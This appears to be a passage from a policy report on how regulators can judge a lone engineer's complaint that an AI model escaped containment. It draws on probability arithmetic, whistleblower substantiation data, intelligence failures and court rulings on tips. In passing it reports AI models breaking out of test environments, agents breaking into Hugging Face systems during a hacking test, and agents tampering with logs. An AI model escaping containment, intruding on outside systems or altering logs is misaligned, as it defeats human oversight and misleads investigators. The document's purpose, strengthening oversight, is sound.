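| Probability of an escape before the report | If false reports arise 0.1% of the time | If 1% of the time | If 5% of the time |
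|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 60% | 13% | 3% |
| 2% | 86% | 38% | 11% |
| 10% | 97% | 77% | 40% |

Reasonable people could disagree about the prior. Before the summer of 2026, an official might have chosen 0.5% or less. After OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of test environments, 10% would be easier to defend, at least for a company running similar tests. The same complaint would raise a prior of 0.5% to 13%, and a prior of 10% to 77%.

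The false-report rate matters just as much. It has to include lies and honest mistakes by everyone at the company who might write to the state, so it should be higher for a developer with 5,000 employees than for one with 200. It also depends on what the report contains. A 5% rate might be reasonable for a vague message that "a model got out", which many people could send. The rate should be lower for a report that gives an exact time and an outside address, because far fewer people could send a false one, particularly if the official has already confirmed one of those details.

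The same calculation can account for a grievance. Suppose an aggrieved engineer would report a real escape 40% of the time instead of 30%, and would make a false report 4% of the time instead of 1%. The likelihood ratio drops from 30 to 10, and the probability of an escape is about 17%. That is less than half the 38% for an engineer without a grievance, but still more than eight times the prior.

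Critics of this method say that the numbers are guesses. *From Unreliable Sources* replies that analysts do not need precise numbers when the competing explanations are far enough apart. This reply is strong when several independent witnesses agree on something unlikely, but weaker for a single report, where defensible inputs give anything from 3% to 97%. The calculation is still useful because it shows which guess matters. If two officials disagree about an order because one assumed a 0.5% prior and the other 10%, they should argue about how often models escape rather than about the engineer's character. Writing down the prior before reading the complaint closely also helps, because an alarming story can make an official think they had expected it all along.

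### When a second report arrives

Suppose a second engineer independently finds the same escape in a different set of logs and reports it. If this report also has a likelihood ratio of 30, the official multiplies the odds by 30 again. The odds rise from 30:49 to 900:49, which is a probability of about 95%.

Now suppose that both engineers learned of the escape from the same internal message. If the message was wrong, both reports are wrong, so the second report adds much less evidence of the escape. It still adds some, because it shows that the message exists and that another person who knows the company's systems took it seriously. With a likelihood ratio of 2, it raises the probability from 38% to about 55%. An official who only counts the reports might not see any difference between the two cases.

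*From Unreliable Sources* treats sources as independent if no information has passed between them, and recommends tracing each account back to its origin to find out. That test is slightly too narrow for an AI company, because two engineers who have never spoken may both rely on the same faulty monitoring tool and so make the same mistake. The test should be whether their errors could share a cause. The essay's method is better than its definition, because tracing each account back far enough would reveal a shared tool or a conversation between the engineers.

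One report can prompt another without spoiling its independence. The essay gives the example of witnesses who have sworn each other to secrecy. Once one of them talks, an investigator can tell the others that somebody has spoken without revealing what that witness said, and they may then decide to give their own accounts. An official who interviews the engineer's colleagues should likewise avoid describing the complaint to them, so that their accounts stay independent.

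Accounts often contain clues about whether they share a source. Two people who saw the same event will usually differ over small details, such as the order in which alarms went off, while matching phrases suggest that both accounts drew on the same document. Accounts from rivals are more likely to be independent than accounts from friends. Independent accounts may be rare inside a frontier developer, because staff on the same team read the same message channels and charts.

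When sources are independent, agreement on details can be very strong evidence. In the essay's example, someone is asked for a seven-digit number they cannot remember, so their guess is worthless. If a second person, questioned separately, gives the same seven digits, the probability that two random guesses would match is one in 10 million. Both people must have got the number from somewhere, although it could be a well-known taxi firm's number rather than the one the analyst wants. Similarly, two engineers who separately name the same machine, minute and outside address are very unlikely to have invented those details, even if the official doubts both of them.

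Agreement on a yes-or-no question is far weaker evidence. Two people who answer at random will agree half the time, and it takes eight such people to bring the chance that they all agree below 1%.

### Why many colleagues with one forecast are not many sources

This is a problem for warnings about the future, which usually consist of a single claim, such as that AI will cause a catastrophe within a few years. When several current and former Anthropic employees echoed Jacob Coxon's warning on the day he made it, as Welch (2026) reported in *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, they were all repeating the same forecast.

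Suppose that a researcher is three times as likely to make such a forecast if it is true as if it is false, and that the official starts from a probability of 2%. If ten researchers reached the forecast independently, the official would multiply the odds by three ten times, and the probability would rise above 99.9%. But if all ten relied on the same test results and arguments, the official would multiply the odds by only about three in total, and the probability would rise to only about 6%.

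Colleagues at an AI company have reason to think alike, because they study the same models and discuss them with one another. A developer known for its interest in safety also tends to attract people who were already worried about AI, so worry among its staff is partly a result of who chose to work there.

Sources can also agree without coordinating because they share an interest. *From Unreliable Sources* notes that much of the general testimony about Iraqi weapons came from opponents of Saddam Hussein's government, who wanted foreign help against it and would probably have said the same things whether or not the weapons existed. AI researchers have no obvious shared interest of this kind, and those who own shares that could lose value in a pause are speaking against their own interest when they report danger.

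The forecast may still be true. Colleagues may agree because they have all seen the same good evidence, some of it from models that nobody outside the company can use. The official should therefore ask what the evidence is and count each piece once, however many people cite it. Another person's agreement adds more if that person was likely to disagree, such as a researcher at another company who had publicly dismissed the danger and changed their mind after running different tests.

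### What silence from other employees shows

In the invented case, the state has heard only from the engineer. Suppose five colleagues could read the same logs. Their silence is evidence against the escape only to the extent that they would have spoken up if it had happened.

If each of the five colleagues had a 10% chance of reporting a real escape, all of them would stay silent 59% of the time. If there was no escape, they would almost certainly stay silent, say 99% of the time. Their silence would therefore lower the official's estimate from 38% to about 27%. If each colleague had a 50% chance of reporting, all five would stay silent only 3% of the time after a real escape. Their silence would then lower the estimate to about 2%, where it stood before the engineer wrote.

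Even the fall to 27% is probably too large. The calculation assumes that each colleague decides independently, but if one is afraid of losing their job, the others probably are too. Some may not have opened the logs that night. Whoever built the failed barrier knows the most about it and also has the most to lose by reporting. Silence on the first day shows almost nothing, because people need time to understand what they saw and to find a lawyer.

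An official can find out how freely people speak at a company, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does at power plants. At the St. Lucie plant in Florida in 2024, one NRC team interviewed 12 people from engineering, maintenance and two other departments and concluded that staff in those departments felt free to raise concerns. A specialist then led interviews with about 75 people in the operations department and found that most operators would not take a nuclear safety concern to their managers because of how senior management had behaved. An engineer's silence would therefore have been stronger evidence that nothing was wrong than an operator's. The operators were still willing to go to the NRC, since allegations from people at the site rose from 4 in 2023 to 20 in 2024, many of them about the operations department.

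Silence also differs from denial. If the official questions the five colleagues privately and each says there was nothing unusual in the logs, their answers are evidence against the escape. The same answers would be weaker evidence if the company's lawyers were in the room.

### What real substantiation rates look like

The figures in the invented case can be compared with the records of agencies that have handled insider reports for decades. A substantiation rate is the share of investigated reports that an agency finds at least partly correct. The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024 gives five-year averages of about 22% for concerns about reactors and 47% for concerns about nuclear materials, such as fuel and medical sources. In 2024 the rates were 18% and 39%, though some of that year's cases were still open.

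The rate is lower at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flight safety in the United States. FLYING's *Report Finds FAA Ignores Many Whistleblower Complaints* summarizes a Seattle Times investigation of 728 safety complaints from 2020 to 2023. The agency found a violation in about 8.5% of them.

These percentages are estimates of how often reported claims are true, so they correspond to the 38% in the invented case, not the 2%. An official who took the NRC's 22% as the prior and multiplied the odds by 30 would get 89%, but would have counted the complaint twice. The official should instead start from 22% for an average report and adjust for how the report in question differs. If, for instance, dated documents accompanied true reports three times as often as false ones, a report that came with them would be about 46% likely to be true.

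Agencies count substantiated reports in different ways, so their rates are hard to compare. The NRC's averages are for single concerns, and a typical allegation contains between one and three. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations Substantiated by CY Received*, a table for individual plants, counts an allegation as substantiated if at least one of its concerns is. If each concern had an independent 22% chance of being substantiated, 53% of allegations with three concerns would count as substantiated. The engineer's complaint contains four claims, so under this method the state could record it as substantiated even if the engineer was wrong about the danger and right only that the company had filed no report.

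The rate also depends on which complaints go into the total. The FAA dismissed nearly 40% of the 728 complaints before any fact-finding. Without those, the share with a violation rises from 8.5% to about 14%. According to AVweb's *Report Finds FAA Ignores Majority Of Whistleblower Complaints*, the agency says it investigates more complaints than the newspaper claimed, and its reasons for dismissing complaints included too little information and allegations it had already received. A second complaint about a real defect could therefore count as one without a violation because the first had arrived earlier.

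"Unsubstantiated" often means that investigators could not tell whether a claim was true, or that they proved only part of it. For example, the NRC received an anonymous concern about the working environment at the Quad Cities plant in Illinois, but it was too vague to evaluate. The NRC's *Office of Investigations Annual Report* for the 2025 fiscal year describes an allegation that trainee reactor operators had deliberately falsified their training records. Investigators found too little evidence of deliberate wrongdoing, but discovered that many people had misunderstood the rules. A person who reported those records would have been wrong about the motive but would still have pointed to a problem that needed fixing.

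Two agencies can reach different verdicts on the same facts. A whistleblower told the US government that the FAA had too few doctors to review pilots' medical certificates on time. According to a letter from the Office of Special Counsel, which handles disclosures by federal employees, the FAA found that its staff had been unable to finish 479 reviews within the 60 days allowed. The FAA concluded that there was no specific danger to the public because such cases were a tiny share of the 445,613 certificates that doctors had issued to pilots in 2023. AVweb's *Whistleblower Prompts FAA Medical Review Changes* reports that the Office of Special Counsel disagreed with the FAA that the safety risk was unsubstantiated. The FAA was judging a complaint about itself, which is a reason to give its verdict less weight, but the agencies disagreed about how much risk is acceptable, not how many reviews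 were late.

### Why the rates transfer poorly to AI

Even within the NRC, the substantiation rate for materials is more than twice the rate for reactors, so there is little reason to expect either rate to fit a different industry. Reactor operators work under detailed technical rules, and an inspector can often compare a complaint with a written requirement. An AI developer's safety framework may be too vague for that comparison, and a regulator might never be able to substantiate a forecast even if it was right.

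The mix of reports would also differ. A large share of the reports the NRC received in 2024 were complaints of discrimination against employees who had raised concerns. Companies officially submitted 48% of that year's concerns about deliberate or careless rule-breaking, often after investigating their own staff. Neither kind of report resembles one from an engineer who tells the state that a model has escaped and that the employer is hiding it.

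It is hard to say whether the share of reports that are true would be higher or lower for AI than for nuclear power. Nuclear workers can report to an established federal program, which makes it easier to raise a doubtful concern. An AI researcher who could lose valuable stock may wait until they are nearly certain, which would raise the share of true reports. But AI developers understand their systems less well than reactor operators do, so honest mistakes should be more common.

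The NRC can also spend most of a year investigating a report before it learns whether the report was correct. Its investigators closed 62 investigations in the 2025 fiscal year, all within 12 months. The official with the engineer's complaint, however, has to estimate the danger while the model is still training.

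## When is it safe to act on a single source?

An official who receives an engineer's complaint about an AI developer may never receive a second report. In 2003 the United States used the claims of an Iraqi defector known as Curveball to help justify invading Iraq, and the claims were false. Two US agencies later drew different results from accurate warnings by individuals. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services inspected the blood-testing company Theranos after a former employee complained, and found serious problems in its lab. The Securities and Exchange Commission received repeated warnings about the investment manager Bernard Madoff from the analyst Harry Markopolos, but failed to uncover the fraud.

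### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

Curveball arrived in Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) uses declassified documents and officials' memoirs to trace what followed. Curveball told the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, that laboratories on trucks were making biological weapons. The BND shared his statements with the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which sent almost 100 reports based on them to other US agencies between January 2000 and September 2001.

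The Silberman-Robb Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed to examine US intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, gave the fullest account of the American mistakes in its 2005 report. In the late 1990s, US agencies thought Iraq could have biological weapons. In October 2002 they told the government with "high confidence" that it did, largely because of Curveball. Secretary of State Colin Powell described the alleged mobile laboratories to the UN Security Council in February 2003, six weeks before the invasion. Investigators searched Iraq after the war and found none. Two trailers that had looked suspicious were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

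American intelligence officers could not question Curveball. The BND told them that he refused to speak to Americans and knew no English. Only one American official met him before the war, in May 2000, to check for signs that he had been exposed to a biological weapon or vaccinated against one. The results were inconclusive, but the official noticed that Curveball had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English. Everyone else in Washington worked from English translations of German reports on what he had said in English and Arabic.

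Nobody in the US government took responsibility for finding out who Curveball was. The DIA unit that circulated his reports saw itself as a "conduit" and left the checking to analysts. They could tell whether his story was consistent and technically possible, but not whether he had been where he claimed. After the war, investigators spoke to his former supervisors and family and obtained his travel records. His employer had fired him in 1995, the year he said his office began the secret program. He claimed he was present when an accident killed 12 workers in 1998, but he was abroad at the time.

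Those interviews would have been nearly impossible while Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq, but analysts could check Curveball's account against satellite images without access to him or his colleagues. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that the images showed a wall across the route he said the trailers used at one site. Analysts set the problem aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall, and the agency withdrew his reports.

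Analysts reasoned the same way about searches that found nothing. In one memorandum, the CIA treated years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors as a sign that the laboratories were well hidden. An AI regulator could make the same mistake with the engineer's complaint. If the network logs show no outside connection, the company may have altered them, but an official who always assumes so makes the complaint impossible to disprove.

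### How the warnings got lost

Intelligence officials had doubts about Curveball before the war. In early 2001 the BND described him as "out of control" and could not find him. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that much of his reporting was probably true but that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* reports that some CIA officials also noticed that his memory improved while he was seeking an immigration deal and got worse once he had it.

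Tyler Drumheller, who led the CIA's European division, said that a BND representative told him over lunch in the autumn of 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator. Prados notes that the CIA's director, George Tenet, later wrote that the representative denied saying this and had warned only that Curveball was a single source whose information nobody could verify. Even the milder warning should have mattered, because the case that the laboratories existed depended on that one source. Drumheller passed the conversation on but thought it "no big deal" because he assumed that the analysts had other evidence.

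In December 2002 one of Drumheller's officers, Margaret Henoch, argued at a CIA meeting that nobody had properly vetted Curveball and that the agency should not rely on him. An analyst of Iraq's biological weapons program defended him. The official who had called the meeting deferred to the analyst as the expert on the case and played down Henoch's objections in a written summary. The Silberman-Robb Commission concluded that criticism of Curveball grew less pointed as people wrote it down and passed it up to senior managers. Tenet and his deputy said they had not heard before the war that Curveball might be a fabricator, and the commission found no evidence that anyone had told Powell.

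A regulator could guard against this by asking someone who did not write the initial assessment to review the source. The person who will sign the order should also read any objections in the objectors' own words.

### How repetition looked like confirmation

The October 2002 assessment cited multiple sources for the mobile laboratories. Besides about 100 reports from Curveball, the agencies had one report each from three other people. One, an asylum seeker, took back his claims in October 2003. Another described production units on trucks and railway cars, but investigators later found no trace of them. The third was linked to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group opposed to Saddam Hussein. The DIA had declared him a fabricator in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report, so analysts began using it again two months later. When Powell told the Security Council that other sources had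 corroborated Curveball's account, he did not know that the DIA had declared one of them a fabricator.

Other apparent support depended on Curveball himself. Analysts confirmed that places he described existed, but, as Henoch objected, this showed only that he had been there. A CIA summary also offered as evidence the claim that US contractors had replicated his design and that it worked. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2006), the arms control expert Milton Leitenberg investigated this claim and concluded that nobody had built even a mock-up; apparently there were only drawings.

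Some chemical weapons analysts had doubted that Iraq held large stocks, but the reports of a hidden biological weapons program also helped persuade them that it did.

Something similar could happen to the engineer's complaint. California's attorney general might pass it to OES and to a federal agency, and an employee at either agency might describe it to a journalist. An official could then have a state file, a federal memo and a newspaper story that all came from the engineer. Each copy should therefore carry a note of its origin, and if the complaint turns out to be false, someone has to withdraw every copy.

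Besides criticizing the vetting, the commission questioned whether the agencies should have based such a broad conclusion on one person they had never been able to interview, even if they had had no reason to doubt him.

### Erika Cheung and Theranos

Theranos was a California company that said it could run many medical tests on a few drops of blood. Erika Cheung worked in its laboratory in 2013 and 2014 and saw quality checks fail. In September 2015 she complained to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that regulates clinical laboratories.

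CMS sent inspectors, so it did not have to decide whether to believe her. A later letter from CMS to the company shows that the visit, which ended on site on 20 November 2015, combined a complaint investigation with the renewal of the laboratory's certificate. In January 2016 the agency told Theranos that problems with its hematology (blood cell) tests put patients in "immediate jeopardy". G2 Intelligence's *CMS Issues Deficiency Letter to Theranos* explains that this is a legal category for failures that have caused serious harm or are likely to cause it at any time. Theranos had 10 days to produce a plan of correction.

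The inspectors found that Theranos had kept running tests on patients despite erratic quality control results, according to Fortune (2016). Over six months, 81 patients had received hematology results without adequate quality control. Theranos asked for more time and replied on 12 February. On 18 March CMS rejected the reply because it did not credibly show that the laboratory had fixed the problems, as Dark Daily (2016) reported. The agency proposed sanctions and let the company contest them in writing before imposing any. Theranos eventually agreed not to own or operate a clinical laboratory for two years, and CMS reduced the fine to $30,000 and let the company keep its certificates, according to The Scientist's *Theranos in Hot Water with CMS*.

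By the time CMS proposed sanctions, its case rested on what its inspectors had found, so Theranos would have gained little by discrediting Cheung. KQED's *Government Says Theranos Lab Problems Pose Immediate Jeopardy to Patients* includes a company statement that CMS had made no findings on several of the critics' claims, including that managers had told staff to keep testing patients despite signs of trouble and that an employee had deleted quality control data. The inspectors did establish that testing had continued, though not necessarily who had ordered it. CMS could act on what it had confirmed without resolving the other claims.

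Theranos is an imperfect model for an AI emergency. CMS already had the power to inspect laboratories and written standards to judge them by. Cheung was not quite a single source, because the Wall Street Journal published its own doubts about Theranos in October 2015, before the inspectors had finished. Almost four months passed between the end of the visit and the proposed sanctions, and some training runs take less time than that.

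### Harry Markopolos and Bernard Madoff

Harry Markopolos warned the SEC about Bernard Madoff as an outsider who had never worked for him. Markopolos was an analyst at a competing investment firm in Boston, which wanted a product that could match Madoff's unusually steady returns. He decided that the returns were impossible and wrote to the SEC several times from 2000 onward. He titled his 2005 memo "The World's Largest Hedge Fund Is a Fraud".

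Harry Markopolos told the SEC that Bernard Madoff was running a fraud, and the agency could have tested much of his case without trusting him. He calculated that Madoff's stated strategy would have required more stock-index options than existed on the exchange, which staff could have checked against market data. The agency opened an investigation, but its staff spent most of their effort on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser. They accepted Madoff's explanations even when his answers conflicted, and they never confirmed with an independent party that his trades had taken place. When Madoff confessed in December 2008, his clients' statements showed about $65 billion, most of it fictitious.

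The SEC Office of Inspector General's 477-page *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009) found no evidence that improper ties to Madoff had influenced the staff's work, according to the summary in beSpacific's *Executive Summary, Investigation of Failure of the SEC*. The agency had received "more than ample information" in detailed complaints and had failed to use it.

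CMS and the SEC each received an accurate warning and opened an inquiry. CMS examined the laboratory's own work, while the SEC relied too much on answers from the man under suspicion. These two cases and Curveball's, like the public reports about AI, are known because of how they ended. They are therefore better evidence of how officials mishandle reports than of how often single sources are right.

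### How US courts treat tips

Police officers also have to decide whether one person's word justifies immediate action. American courts have reviewed many of these decisions under the Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. The cases involve the same problem of acting on a report before anyone has checked it, though they do not settle when a state may order a company to stop training a model.

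In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an anonymous letter that accused a married couple of dealing drugs. The writer predicted that the wife would drive to Florida and that the husband would fly there and drive the car back. Officers watched the husband fly down and start the drive home, and a judge then issued a search warrant. Some courts had required separate proof of an informant's honesty and of a good basis for the claim. The Supreme Court instead weighed all the circumstances together, so that strength on one point could make up for weakness on the other. It also gave significant value to details that police had confirmed themselves.

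Weighing everything together is flexible, but it can go wrong, as it did when CIA analysts let Curveball's technical detail make up for the lack of vetting. It is much safer when someone has independently confirmed a detail that bears on the accusation.

In a later case, an anonymous caller told Miami police that a young Black man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers found three young men there, searched all of them and took a gun from the one in the plaid shirt, who was 15. In *Florida v. J.L.*, Ginsburg (2000) wrote for a unanimous court that the search was unlawful. The caller's description of the young man helped police find the right person, but any passerby could have given it, and it did not show that the caller knew about a hidden gun. The court judged the officers by what they had known before the search, so finding the gun did not make the search lawful.

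Both points apply to the engineer's report. Naming the right model and computing cluster, like describing the plaid shirt, identifies the target but doesn't show that the allegation is true. If a state halts a training run because of a rumor that happens to be true, it has been lucky, and the same practice will also halt harmless runs.

In *Prado Navarette v. California* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that an anonymous 911 call justified a traffic stop. The caller had reported that a pickup truck ran her off a California highway, and had given its model and license plate. About 18 minutes later an officer found the truck 19 miles farther south, and he soon pulled it over. Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, called it a close case but found the call reliable enough because the caller claimed to have experienced the event, reported it promptly and used a system that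 can trace callers.

In his dissent in *Lorenzo Prado Navarette and Jose Prado Navarette, Petitioners v. California*, Scalia (2014) thought the tip justified watching the truck but not stopping it. He objected that claiming to be an eyewitness does not make a statement true, and that call tracing deters liars only if they know about it. Police had also followed the truck for five minutes without seeing the driver do anything wrong, which he thought undermined the suspicion that the driver was drunk.

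That distinction would be useful to an AI regulator, which can often inspect a developer before ordering a halt. The engineer is also a better source than either caller, because the attorney general knows the engineer's identity and can question them.

### Would a warning of an AI catastrophe count as a bomb threat?

In *Florida v. J.L.*, Florida asked for an exception that would let police search anyone whom a tip accused of illegally carrying a gun. The Supreme Court refused, because anyone could then have police search an enemy by making one phone call. But it left open whether a report of a bomb would need the same signs of reliability. The Justice Department's brief in the case had argued that courts should consider how serious and immediate a threat is, and gave the example of a person carrying a bomb outside a courthouse.

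A supporter of fast AI regulation could argue that the same reasoning covers a model able to attack a power grid. If a report has only a 5% chance of being true but thousands of people could die, waiting for better evidence may be much worse than a needless search. This is a good reason to accept weaker evidence when delay could be deadly, but it supports a quick inspection better than a long halt. The comparison with a bomb also fails in several ways.

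Searching a bag takes a minute and shows whether it contains a bomb. For a report that a model has escaped, the closest equivalent is an inspection of the company's systems. Halting a training run is far more expensive than searching a bag, and it does not show whether the model escaped.

The danger in a bomb report also follows directly from the fact reported, whereas an official who learns from the engineer of a past escape must still infer that a catastrophe is near. Scalia similarly objected that one dangerous maneuver by the truck did not show that its driver was drunk and would soon make another. His objection has less force if the company has kept the model running behind weak barriers, because the cause of the first escape may still be there.

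Delay also weakens a claim of emergency. Verdict's *The U.S. Supreme Court Considers Anonymous Tips* (2013) points out that police who truly suspected a bomb would act at once, so it is odd for them to claim an emergency after following a driver for several minutes. A state that held the engineer's complaint for two weeks and then ordered a halt without a hearing would face the same criticism, since it could have used that time to investigate. A report that the model was already outside the network and copying itself to other machines would be much closer to a bomb tip.

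There is also a risk of abuse, because accusers can freely exaggerate the danger. If the size of the alleged harm could replace evidence, the most extreme accusations would get the fastest action. Exceptions also tend to spread. *Danger, Danger, Dicta*, a Vermont Law Review note, describes how lower courts disagreed about the bomb remark after 2000. Some used it to uphold stops of suspected drunk drivers, reasoning that drunk driving was "not at all unlike a bomb". An exception for AI catastrophes could expand to cover ordinary safety complaints.

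Ginsburg also left room for different rules in places where people expect less privacy, such as airports and schools. In *K.P. v. State*, a Florida court accepted an anonymous tip that a student had a gun, partly because students have less privacy at school and partly because they needed protection. Some businesses can also expect less privacy. The Supreme Court has allowed warrantless inspections in a few closely regulated industries, including mining and firearms sales, but it has not added AI development to them.

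### How a lone AI insider can be mistaken or misused

AI companies may divide sensitive work so that each team knows only its own part. An engineer might see a model contact an outside machine without knowing that a security team had rented the machine as a practice target. A manager who knew both teams' plans could explain this quickly, but the engineer may not be able to ask without revealing their suspicions.

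Insiders can also mistake a test result for a real event. Developers measure hacking skill by having models attack imitation computer systems, and the log of a successful test can look like the log of a crime. Companies can also mistake a real attack for a test. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they broke into Hugging Face's real systems, so a company doesn't answer the complaint by saying it was only running a test. The logs may also be false if the model has tampered with them, as METR found OpenAI's agents had done.

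People can also forge documents. Log files and chat messages are mostly plain text, so AI tools can quickly produce many consistent pages of them. In March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency announced that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. One clue was a letter signed in the name of a minister who had left office years earlier. A forger inside an AI company would be less likely to get the names wrong. A genuine log with a few altered lines would be especially hard to detect, because nearly everything an official checked would be correct. The engineer could also pass on someone else's forgery in good faith.

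Halting one frontier developer helps its competitors, so a rival could encourage an angry employee to complain or feed a false story to someone who believes it. Foreign governments and investors who have bet against the company's shares could have similar motives. According to the Silberman-Robb Commission, the CIA concluded that the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, had directed a defector who gave US intelligence a false account of a nuclear facility. The CIA found no sign that the group was behind Curveball, and suspected that he lied to win permanent asylum. Markopolos worked for a competitor of Madoff and was right about Madoff's fraud, so a rival's involvement justifies checking a claim more carefully but not discarding it.

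### The case against requiring two sources

A regulator could try to prevent these mistakes by refusing to act until two people have reported the same thing, but this rule could silence the only person who knows. If a single engineer was on duty when the model escaped, there may be no other witness. An engineer who knew the regulator needed a second source might have to recruit a colleague, who could tell the company. Developers would also have a reason to let as few employees as possible know about their most dangerous projects.

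The rule would not have prevented the mistake over Iraq, either. Three other sources appeared to corroborate Curveball's claims, so the claims would have passed whether or not those sources were independent.

It would be better to require a second piece of evidence, which doesn't have to come from another insider. For the engineer's complaint, it could be a record on one of the outside machines or something an inspector sees at the company. It has to be about the escape itself, because confirming where the engineer works would repeat the mistake analysts made when they confirmed the buildings Curveball described.

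One credible report is enough for the state to start looking for corroborating evidence. Stopping a training run on one engineer's word alone is much riskier. But if the engineer says that a model's escape is still in progress, waiting even a day for confirmation may be riskier than stopping the run.

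## How can a report be checked quickly?

An official who receives the engineer's complaint might find out within two days whether a computer outside the company logged a connection from the model. Finding out whether the new barriers will work could take weeks. The order of the checks also matters, because the company will learn from some of them that someone has complained.

The table covers the engineer's first claim, that the model reached other people's computers. The times are rough estimates that assume the agency has trained staff and the company cooperates.

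| Check | What would support the claim | What would count against it | Time | Risk of exposing the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview the engineer | Times, addresses and names that officials can check | Signs that the engineer mistook a practice network for the internet | Half a day | Low, if they meet away from work |
| Ask the owner of the outside machine | A record of the visit at the stated minute | Complete logs without one | One or two days | Low |
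| Order the company to keep its records | Deletions after the order arrives | Nothing, since the order only saves evidence | Hours | Depends on the wording |
| Read the company's filings and statements | A statement that conflicts with the evidence | An earlier filing that explains the event | A day | None |
| Question colleagues separately | The same details from someone who saw different records | A colleague who can document an authorized test | Two days to a week | High |
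| Obtain logs and test results | Traffic from the model to the outside machine | Proof that another program sent the traffic | Days to weeks | High if the request is narrow |
| Repeat the test | The model tries to get out again | Repeated runs in which it does not try | Weeks | Low by this stage |
| Hear the company | An admission | A test plan dated before the event | A day to a week | High |

### Interviewing the engineer

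The official should let the engineer tell the whole story, then go back over it and ask how the engineer knows each part. Suppose the engineer says that the model got onto a stranger's server at 2:14 a.m. The engineer saw only a line in a log with a time, an address and an account name. The engineer inferred that the model was using the account, which is safe only if nothing else runs under that name. The engineer also inferred that the server belonged to a stranger, and may have only a colleague's word that the company never reported the escape. Once the official has separated what the engineer saw, inferred and heard, it is clear which parts the logs could settle and which need another witness.

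People are also better at describing what they saw than at estimating quantities. METR (2026), discussing its own survey on AI tools, considers surveys useful and cheap but warns that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. The engineer can probably say which alarms went off, but an estimate of how likely the barriers are to fail would mean little without reasons.

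The official also needs to know where the company stores the logs, who else can read them, whether anyone was running an authorized hacking test that night, and whether the engineer has told anyone else. The most urgent question is how soon the company deletes its logs, because the state must order it to keep them before then. The official should not send the engineer back to copy the logs, because copying them would leave a trace under the engineer's name and could break trade secret rules, and the state can demand the same files itself.

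### Asking the owner of the outside machine

If the engineer remembers the outside address, officials can find out who runs that machine and ask them whether it recorded a visit at 2:14 a.m. This is the quickest strong check, and officials can do it without involving the company or mentioning an insider.

Suppose, for illustration, that the owner would find such a record 80% of the time after a real escape, since some people keep poor logs, and 20% of the time when there was no escape, since the engineer may have misread a real but innocent connection. The complaint alone justified a 38% probability of an escape. A matching record would raise that to about 71%, and finding no record would lower it to about 13%.

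The record shows that the engineer did not invent the visit, but the company may have rented the machine as a practice target. So the official should also ask the owner about any dealings with the company. If an owner would deny any dealings 95% of the time after a real escape and 10% of the time otherwise, a denial would raise the probability of a real escape from 71% to about 96%.

### Securing the company's records

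Besides network logs, the company should keep other evidence the official needs, including security alerts, staff messages, the settings of the old and new barriers, and a copy of the model as it was on the night in question, which investigators can easily forget. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explains that outside researchers examining the Hugging Face break-ins could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. Shutting down a dangerous model is sensible, but an order can require the company to keep a copy that investigators could later run in a sealed network.

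Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI about the same incident, *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026), has useful wording on preserving documents. OpenAI must not destroy relevant documents and must tell the state at once if any are lost. If a document no longer exists, the company must say who destroyed it, when, how and why. These details make a suspicious gap in the records easier to investigate.

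Two other demands in the subpoena would be dangerous to copy in a case like the engineer's. Alabama told OpenAI to identify every employee who had raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing, and to produce all documents about those concerns. Investigators have good reason to want these witnesses, but the company has to compile the list, which would give its lawyers and managers a directory of internal critics. An official could instead ask for the complaints with a code in place of each name, and request the names of a few people later.

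A company that receives a preservation order learns that the state is interested in something. The state can reveal less by sending every frontier developer in California the same letter, which covers several months of records. Saving so many logs costs money, but far less than a pause in training.

### Reading what the company has already said

The state can search its own files for an incident report in an hour. It can read the company's safety framework and public statements in perhaps a day, without alerting the company.

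The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI, for example, can be checked by comparing the company's own documents. According to Forlini, the framework that OpenAI published in May 2026 said the company would assign each new model a risk tier for each of four dangers, including loss of control. The Midas Project looked for these tiers in the safety documents for models released since then and found none. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with the law and that its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. The comparison seems to establish that the tiers are missing, so the remaining question is whether OpenAI's other assessments are legally sufficient.

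In the engineer's case, this check mainly helps test the claim that the company broke a rule. The documents are unlikely to show whether the model escaped, since a company hiding an escape would leave it out of them.

### Questioning colleagues and collecting logs

Questioning colleagues carries the most risk of exposing the engineer, because so few of them could read the same log. To reduce that risk, the official can separately interview everyone who was on duty over a period of several weeks, along with some staff from unrelated teams, and begin with an open question such as whether anything unusual happened on the network. This takes longer, and most of the interviews will produce nothing, but they would be worthwhile if someone volunteered the same minute and address after seeing them in a different system.

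Officials can get logs faster by demanding three months of outgoing traffic records from every training cluster than by demanding "all documents relating to" an escape. A technician can copy the traffic records without judging their relevance, while company lawyers would have to decide which documents relate to an escape, which can take weeks. Requesting records from every cluster also helps to protect the engineer, and an inspector who already has a time and an address can still find the right entry quickly.

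The company's copy of the logs may be incomplete or altered, so inspectors should compare it with the logs from the outside machine and from the company's internet provider. Two sets of logs that agree are strong evidence, unless the same person or model could have changed both.

### Repeating the test and hearing the company

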